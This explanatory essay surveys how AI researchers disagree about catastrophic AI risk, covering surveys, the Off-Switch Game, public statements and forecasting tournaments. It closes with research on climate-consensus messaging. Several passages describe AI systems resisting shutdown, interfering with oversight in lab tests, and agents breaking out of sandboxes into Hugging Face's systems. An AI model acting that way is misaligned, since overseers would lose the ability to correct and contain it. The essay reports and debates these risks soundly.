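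Another criticism is that survey respondents may overstate very small probabilities. In one experiment outside the AI field, college graduates who read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI researchers, too, may write 5% when they mean a far smaller probability.

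Grace replies that a person who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who had thought less. If reflection greatly reduced the estimates, theirs would be lower. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole result is an error of scale, but they can't rule out that a percentage format raises people's answers. The team could test this by giving half of its next sample the lightning example.

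Grace concedes that the questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and Grace thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Many headlines omit this, but saying that "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" overstates what the respondents said.

### Who did not reply

Grace points out that a 15% response rate is normal for the field. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but only about 10% would be typical for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. Even so, the sample could be biased if worried researchers were more likely to reply.

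As precautions, the team paid respondents, in many cases $50, and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so not many people quit over the questions about extinction. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and response rates hardly changed. Only 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

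The best evidence comes from respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, and their median was also 5%. The survey also had some known biases by group. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

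If researchers who did not reply were ten percentage points more likely than respondents to give an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, that would be enough to bring the median below 5%. On the question that everyone received, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance and 42% gave it less. Out of every 100 researchers invited, 15 replied, and about six of these answered below 5%. The median for all 100 would fall below 5% if 44 of the other 85, or 52%, would also have answered below 5%.

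Nonresponse therefore makes the exact median unreliable, but it casts much less doubt on the finding that many researchers see a serious risk. If only 20% of the people who didn't respond would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, about half the rate among respondents, more than a fifth of everyone invited would still hold that view.

By the same standard, the survey of greatest worries is more vulnerable to response bias. Grace notes that its response rate was about 4%, that its analysis omits 20% of completed surveys, and that it reports no attempt to measure bias. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. But bias would have to be enormous to reduce a majority to 3.4%, so their main finding holds even though the exact percentage may be wrong.

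### Agreement at different levels of claim

AI researchers agree more on some kinds of survey questions than on others. Most of the questions have been about forecasts and preferences, so the surveys contain little about what is already happening.

| Level of claim | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it happening? | Has progress in your area sped up during your career? (2023) | 60% said it was faster in the second half, 17% in the first |
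| What causes it? | Is it an important problem that AI may do what people ask for instead of what they want? (2023) | 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field |
| How large will it be? | Is AGI inevitable? (2024) | 51% agreed, 24% disagreed |
| How harmful will it be? | Could AI plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war? (2022) | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed |
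| What should be done? | Should society give AI safety research more priority? (2023) | 70% said yes |
| What should be done? | Should AI be developed as quickly as possible? (2024) | 29% agreed, about 40% disagreed |

The question about nuclear war went to researchers in computational linguistics, who study language with computers, and 327 of 6,323 (about 5%) took part. The result need not conflict with the 58% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance a year later, because the word "plausibly" leaves each person to decide how probable something must be before it counts. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably give either answer, which is a good reason to ask for numbers despite their faults.

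Researchers agree most clearly about what to do on safety research. Support for more of it grew from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In a smaller survey published in 2025, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Among 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

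However, people can want more safety research without being very alarmed. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or who cares mainly about bias and reliability, can still think the field has had too little money and attention. Grace and colleagues also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding the research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents who thought the gap between what people ask for and what they want was an important problem did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

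Researchers disagreed in 2023 about how fast AI should progress, though few wanted drastic change. When the team asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster", while 80% chose the current speed or one moderately faster or slower. A year later, O'Donovan's team asked whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour the fastest development and more likely to worry about existential risk, but the comparison does not show whether the same people held both opinions.

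In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The result is hard to compare with the 2023 answers, because the earlier question was about all AI progress and offered no option to stop. A researcher could want the most advanced systems to slow down while other AI progress speeds up.

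Employees of the leading AI companies made a more limited request in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers cannot tell from the number of signatures what share of the employees agree, which is also true of the 2023 extinction letter. The request is also easier to accept than a slowdown, because someone who is happy with the present speed may still want governments to be able to reduce it later. None of the large surveys has asked researchers about that option.

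## Who disagrees about AI catastrophe, and why

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

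Climate science has no comparable split among its leaders. When Anderegg and colleagues ranked climate researchers by how much they had published, almost everyone in the top 200 belonged to the convinced group. A similar ranking of AI researchers would put Hinton, Bengio and LeCun near the top. Prominent AI researchers also give very different probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%.

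### The argument that AI could escape control

The case for worry starts with the observation that a system will usually do better at its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running and gains resources. A capable enough system might therefore resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to. Safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't finish the job if someone switches it off.

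Russell and three colleagues analysed this problem in a 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to its owner. Acting at once yields U, and switching itself off yields zero. It can also wait for the owner, who will allow the action if U is positive and press the off switch if U is negative. Suppose U is equally likely to be +10 or −6. Acting at once yields 2 on average, while waiting yields (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. A robot built to maximise the owner's benefit will therefore leave the off switch working.

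Now suppose the robot is certain that U is 2. Acting and waiting both yield 2, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, acting at once is better. Russell concludes that developers should build machines that remain uncertain about what people want, because a machine confident in the wrong goal has no reason to accept correction. The proof does not show how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty. It also assumes that the owner usually judges U correctly, which is harder when the machine understands the situation better than the owner.

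Hinton adds that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and that copies of an AI system can share what they learn far faster than people can. According to Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Hinton said in November 2026 that "alien beings" now being created could threaten humanity, and warned of an AI "Chernobyl". CBS News reported Bengio's most recent warning the same month in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that answers questions without pursuing its own goals. If this approach works, people could have much of the benefit of advanced AI without the tendency to resist shutdown, although companies might still prefer to sell agents.

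The argument is weakest where it moves from an idealised goal-seeker to real systems. In laboratory tests, models have interfered with oversight, but this doesn't show that future systems will hold stable goals across many situations or gain enough power to enforce them. Much of the disagreement is about these two claims.

### LeCun and other sceptics about superintelligence

LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover is science fiction and that existing AI is not clever enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). He argued that current systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, and that they don't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He said this would require a different kind of AI. LeCun also expects progress to come gradually in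 many separate fields, so no system will suddenly gain superhuman powers. He thinks that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if proper safety standards are in place.

The exception for mathematics and software is large because AI research consists mostly of both. A system that excelled only at these could still do much of the design work for its successors, including the new kind LeCun has in mind.

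The comparison with jets depends on whether people get the chance to learn from failures. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed what had gone wrong. If AI improves as gradually as LeCun expects, companies can do the same. Those who fear loss of control reply that a sufficiently capable system could prevent people from correcting it, so people might not recover from the first serious failure.

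They also interpret the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face differently. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun told Forlini. In his account, OpenAI had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, isolated environments for testing software. He may well be right, but the worry remains, because Russell's concern is that a machine will pursue the goal it was given through any gap its designers left open. LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable", but companies do not always prevent the accidents they could, and the remaining question is whether companies under commercial pressure will build better sandboxes before agents become more capable.

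Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, agrees with LeCun that the debate has gone wrong. In an interview with *Libération* (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said such talk was harmless as a sideline but very harmful to young people and to technological development once it dominated the discussion. He argued that many of those raising the alarm are young employees who don't do engineering work and enjoy feeling virtuous. That may describe some of them, but Hinton and Bengio, who have also raised the alarm, have spent their careers building these systems.

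In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also trace the debate to science fiction, in particular the 1990s work of Vernor Vinge, a novelist who popularised the idea of a "Singularity". The mathematician I. J. Good had already described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Where an idea came from is also poor evidence of whether it is true, since novelists wrote about trips to the moon before anyone made one.

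Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, has argued that AI will probably succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Someone with this view could agree with Hinton about what is likely to happen but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe. Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment can't detect this kind of disagreement.

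### Slow effects and social resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that inventions change society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use them, which usually takes decades. They also object to treating AI as a separate species with a will of its own.

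The essay responds to fears that AI will cause disaster by pursuing the wrong goal. It argues that organisations give a system control over important matters only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, so an AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail early and never get much power. This is a good account of how hospitals or banks adopt technology, but it applies less well to a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterwards. It also assumes that AI gets power only when somebody grants it, but Hugging Face had never adopted the agents that broke into its systems.

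Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position in a way that allows more for both rapid progress and risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They place themselves between people who believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle in society and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They think some of the AI industry's strongest critics share the belief of many AI chief executives that superintelligence would be all-powerful, and differ only in wanting to slow it down.

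Medicine is their main example. AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so patients would benefit only if regulators and researchers also found safe ways to test drugs faster. They want many kinds of defence against risks, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. The call for defence fits the Hugging Face case better than the argument about gradual adoption does, because a well-defended company is safer whether or not its attacker's developer made a mistake.

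Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they propose to test it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first experiment, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer systems. If reviewers started accepting the papers, one of the main reasons for expecting slow change would weaken.

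### The argument that extinction talk distracts

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks warnings of AI catastrophe help the companies that issue them. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her argument that company leaders market their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems", and that they lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Gebru calls this regulatory capture, an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it. In a podcast the following month, introduced in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she stressed the environmental damage done by data centres, which she doesn't think are really necessary.

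In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "doomers", who fear AI will destroy humanity, and "boosters", who expect it to solve humanity's problems, are alike in believing that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a September 2026 newsletter, quotes the book's verdict that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is "thin", perhaps "even nonexistent".

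The claim that evidence is "nonexistent" is partly right but overstated. Nobody has observed anything close to an extinction caused by AI, and a break-in at one company falls far short of that. But researchers have documented some of the behaviour that the scenarios depend on, such as interfering with oversight.

Gebru has good reason to distrust companies that warn about their own products while asking to police themselves. But the warnings may not work as advertising. LeCun, who also thinks they are exaggerated, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Commercial motives also don't easily explain the warnings of Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

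In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This result applies to readers of a short text. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, so they may still have to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe.

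### What people sign

Large groups of experts have also issued joint statements. The three best known contain different requests, and people with quite different views could sign any of them.

| Statement | What it asks for | Who could sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Anyone who thinks the risk deserves serious work, including people building advanced AI |
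| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support | People who fear extinction, and people who mainly fear job losses or concentrated power |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | People who want to slow down now, and people who only want to be able to |

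The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement, which did not oblige them to change anything, but none of them signed the 2025 statement, which called for a halt to work their companies were pursuing. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed both. People with no background in AI also signed the 2025 statement, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, so its total number of signatures is a poor measure of expert opinion.

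The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition for ending the ban. Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But with experts this divided, the condition would keep the ban in place for a long time. Someone would also have to decide whose agreement counts. Researchers who see little danger could fairly object that the condition makes their disagreement a reason to stop their work.

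*Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatures, more than at its release. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, whose company employed LeCun until he left to start his own. Concern about the speed of AI research therefore extends to senior people at several competing companies, though they do not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

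In their published comments, the signatories give quite different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, supported the request but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

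People who disagree with a warning occasionally organise too. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. As with the Oregon Petition, the number of signatures is little evidence of how common the view is in the field.

### Familiarity with safety research

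People who can read the same research may disagree so much about AI catastrophe because many AI researchers don't know the arguments. Severin Field, a researcher on a fellowship in Cambridge, tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

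The answers formed two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future AIs will have no goals of their own, and that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to favour caution and to expect self-preservation drives to emerge. The sample was divided on most of these questions. For example, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 51% expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

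Many respondents were unfamiliar with safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 58% were equally unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, only 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

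In this sample, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

A few safety researchers may also explain much of the gap. About 25 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, and 15% of them, or about four people, agreed with the claim about turning AI off. The sample included up to ten safety researchers, many from Field's own fellowship programme, and they disagreed strongly with the claim. If all ten were among the 25 and none agreed, then four of the other 15, or 27%, did. That is much closer to 41%, and with so few people the remaining difference could easily be chance.

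Even a strong correlation would not show that ignorance causes low concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read safety research and learn its vocabulary. Some of the terms come from a small community whose members mostly share that worry, so familiarity with them partly reflects contact with the community. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor have argued publicly with its members for years and still do not share their worry.

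Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article. Their opinions hardly changed. If missing information were the main cause of low concern, the warnings should have had some effect, although a reading that takes under five minutes is a weak test.

### Companies and universities

Interviews give a better idea of how experts form their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this automation, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles.

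Company researchers said their experience had changed their minds. One recalled the state of the technology two years earlier, and two years before that, and the objections people had raised each time, which "just turned out to be false". Company researchers also see systems that outsiders can't. Sceptics in the study pointed out that companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate what their products will do. Firm believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, so agreement inside a company partly reflects who chose to work there.

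Universities also put pressure on researchers. A professor told the team that academic culture rewards criticism: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another participant said that a researcher who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". One company researcher thought that people at universities could lose their funding for talking about it. Researchers also remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Curry similarly complains that pressure to conform hides dissent in climate science, though in AI different workplaces push researchers in opposite directions.

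Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found seven of the 25 participants through publications on the subject, and recruited ten through personal recommendations and a training programme for safety researchers. Because participants weren't chosen at random, the figure of 20 out of 25 can't represent the field. The study is more useful as evidence of why people disagree, though it can't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from incentives.

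Almost everyone prominent in the dispute has something at stake. Amodei sells the technology he warns about, and LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to it. Safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and Gebru has a forthcoming book. These interests are a reason to check their claims more carefully, but they don't show which side is right, because every side has them.

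### What happened when opponents argued at length

If the disagreement came mainly from missing information or careless thinking, careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasons, and could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments.

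After months of discussion, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The discussion had done little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. Selection may have contributed to the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

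The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason to give less weight to their confidence that AI would develop slowly. But across the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

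In a second project, published in 2024, the institute selected 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read the same material, questioned one another and looked for the sources of their dispute, a method called adversarial collaboration. Neither group moved far towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

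The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

The groups' different starting points help explain why the gap was so persistent. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25 to 1, and a 0.12% chance means odds of about 0.0012 to 1. If both groups accept a finding that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, each should double its odds. The worried group would move from 20% to 33%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, but the gap in percentage points would have widened. To bring the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have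 to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not.

Starting estimates matter a great deal, and people working on AI have little to base them on. Climate scientists can narrow their disagreements with well-tested physics and records of past climates. No comparable theory predicts what goals a trained AI system will have, and nobody has seen a superhuman one. In the 2024 project, the sceptics started from how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity, while the worried group started from what might happen when people create something more intelligent than themselves. Both starting points are reasonable, and evidence about current systems does not clearly favour either.

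### Who counts as an expert

It is also unclear whose opinion should count. Yampolskiy, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, points out that most AI researchers don't specialise in safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. In the same survey, however, safety researchers knew slightly less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning methods. Many AI researchers have barely studied safety, but counting only safety researchers would select people who chose the subject because it worried them.

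The choice of which experts to survey matters less in climate science than in AI risk. Narrow and broad groups of climate researchers give similar answers about the cause of warming, but AI safety leaders put the risk of catastrophe far higher than AI researchers in general do.

No single discipline covers the whole question. Machine-learning researchers know most about what AI systems may become able to do. Security engineers are better placed to judge whether such a system could break into a power station, and economists, political scientists and historians to judge whether companies and governments would respond in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption concerns organisations, so LeCun and Hinton have no special authority on it. Gebru and Bender's claim that companies profit from fear concerns politics and business. Prizes for work on neural networks are good evidence of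 expertise in machine learning but only weak evidence of expertise in these other subjects.

### What opponents have agreed on

People who disagree about catastrophe still agree on some practical matters. In Field's survey, only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments, but almost all of them favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. The two sides of the 2024 adversarial collaboration also came much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance.

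The most detailed agreement came from two groups whose writings people often treat as opposites: Narayanan and Kapoor, and the team at the AI Futures Project that wrote *AI 2027*. That scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within a few years and, in one of its two endings, killing humanity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published that September, included a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions. Two months later, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* listing what they all believed.

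Both teams agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet and will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon, but that it might not arrive this decade. They expected AI to do very well on most existing tests while still failing at some everyday tasks. They described alignment as unsolved and concluded that people should not let AI make important decisions or control critical systems.

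On policy, they supported transparency, outside audits and more government expertise in AI, and they welcomed its wider use in the economy. They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one. They disagreed about how likely that was and how soon it could happen, but a government would need much the same access to company information to find out either way.

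## How news of agreement or disagreement changes beliefs

People are more likely to hear a short summary of expert opinion, such as "97% of climate scientists agree" or "experts are divided", than to read a 400-page review of climate science or an article in which opposing experts work out what they agree on. Psychologists test the effect of such summaries by showing them to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see them. News of agreement clearly changes what people think scientists believe, but it changes people's own beliefs only slightly and their support for policy hardly at all. News of disagreement usually has a small negative effect or none.

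### The gateway belief model

The best-known explanation of how news of agreement changes beliefs is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. In this model, people first receive a consensus message, a statement of what share of experts agree. The message raises their own estimate of that share, called perceived consensus. They then become more inclined to believe that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more. These changes increase their support for action.

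The gateway belief model assumes that people who can't judge the evidence themselves treat agreement among specialists as a sign that a claim is true. Political strategists understood this before psychologists tested it. In 2002 the consultant Frank Luntz warned that public opinion would change if people came to think the science was settled, and he advised making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue" (quoted in van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019, *The Gateway Belief Model*).

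Early evidence for the model came from surveys. McCright (2013) confirmed in a national survey of Americans that people who perceived more scientific agreement were more likely to support climate policy. But political orientation influenced perceived agreement, beliefs and support, so the survey could not show that perceived agreement caused support. People who already wanted action might also have paid more attention to what scientists thought.

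The 2015 study was an experiment with 1,104 Americans. At the start of the survey and again at the end, they estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agreed. In between, most saw a consensus message as text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group saw none. The messages raised people's estimates by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

The team then estimated how changes in one answer were related to changes in the next, on scales from 0 to 100. Each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more support.

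By these figures, the effect shrinks quickly. When perceived consensus rises by 12.8 points, belief that climate change is happening rises by 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.5 points, and belief that humans are causing it rises by 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.9 points. Worry rises by about 1.2 points, a small part of it through the two beliefs. Together, these three changes raise support for action by (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.2 × 0.19), or about half a point out of 100.

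### Effects at each step

For the 2019 replication, researchers recruited 6,301 Americans and disguised the survey's purpose with questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film. Half read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming is happening, and the other half, the control group, sorted words. Those who read the message raised their estimates of scientific agreement by an average of 16.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 in the control group. Their support for action rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 in the control group.

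To compare effects measured on different scales, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.88 means that about 81% of the people who saw the message score above the control group's average. A d of 0.09 means that about 54% do, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people on six continents. Its results look weaker than the American ones, but the two teams calculated d differently. The American researchers, in 2019, divided the effect by the spread in how much people changed, which is smaller than the spread in their answers and so produces a larger d. The middle column below shows the American results recalculated using the spread in answers, for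 a closer comparison.

| Outcome | United States, d as published | United States, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After this adjustment, the two experiments show nearly the same effects on beliefs and worry. The effect on perceived consensus was larger in the American experiment, probably because participants there started with lower estimates. Participants in the 27-country test already thought, on average, that 85% of climate scientists agreed, so the message could correct them by only 12 points. They were mostly educated city dwellers recruited through social media, and people with less education might have learned more from the message.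 The data provided slight evidence against any direct effect on support for action.

Some participants in the 27-country test also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This made them no more worried and no more supportive of action than people who read only the 97% figure. The team suggests that most participants already knew roughly how many scientists saw a crisis, or that 88% was not high enough to persuade them. If the second explanation is right, a large majority may be much less persuasive than near-unanimity.

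Perhaps people support so little extra action because the usual message covers only the cause of warming. Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) tested a message that also addressed policy, in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*. Some of their 1,300 American participants read that only 9% of climate scientists thought there was too much uncertainty to justify immediate policy decisions. Participants who weren't given this information guessed 32%. The message also gave the shares of scientists who agreed that warming was happening and that humans were accelerating it.

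Readers became 5 to 6 points more confident in both claims, but their views on the need for immediate policy did not measurably change. They were also no more willing to give part of a possible $50 prize to a group that promotes energy efficiency. The researchers suggest that people may look to climate scientists for facts but not for policy advice, which also involves costs and ethics. A third group read, without numbers, that an "overwhelming majority" of scientists agreed, and this had no clear effect even on beliefs.

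Van der Linden's team argues that small effects can matter when a message costs almost nothing and reaches a whole population. It calculates that an effect size (d) of 0.15 would raise support from 50% to 54%, enough to decide a close vote. This is a fair case for publicising the consensus, but the published effect on support for action was only 0.09, and the team measured it minutes after people read the message.

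### Objections to the model

Random assignment shows that the message caused the differences between the groups, but it doesn't show that each change in belief caused the next, because participants weren't randomly assigned to be more worried. Some may have taken the survey as a hint that they should care more about the climate, which would have raised both their worry and their support. The correlations would then look much as the model predicts, even if worry had no effect on support.

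Van der Linden and colleagues concede that testing the link between personal beliefs and support would take separate experiments that change those beliefs independently. The 27-country test cannot settle the question either, because its researchers did not measure all the beliefs before people read the message. Rode (2021) explains that experiments test the model directly when they ask the same questions before and after a message, while comparisons between groups test it only indirectly. The effect of consensus messages on perceived consensus is therefore much better established than the rest of the chain.

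Participants may also just repeat the number they have read. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that perceived consensus still rises even when every answer at or near 97% is counted as repetition. People who answered exactly 97% said they found the message more persuasive than others did, and they changed their own beliefs slightly more. Some of them may have been trying to please the researchers, but repetition doesn't explain the whole result.

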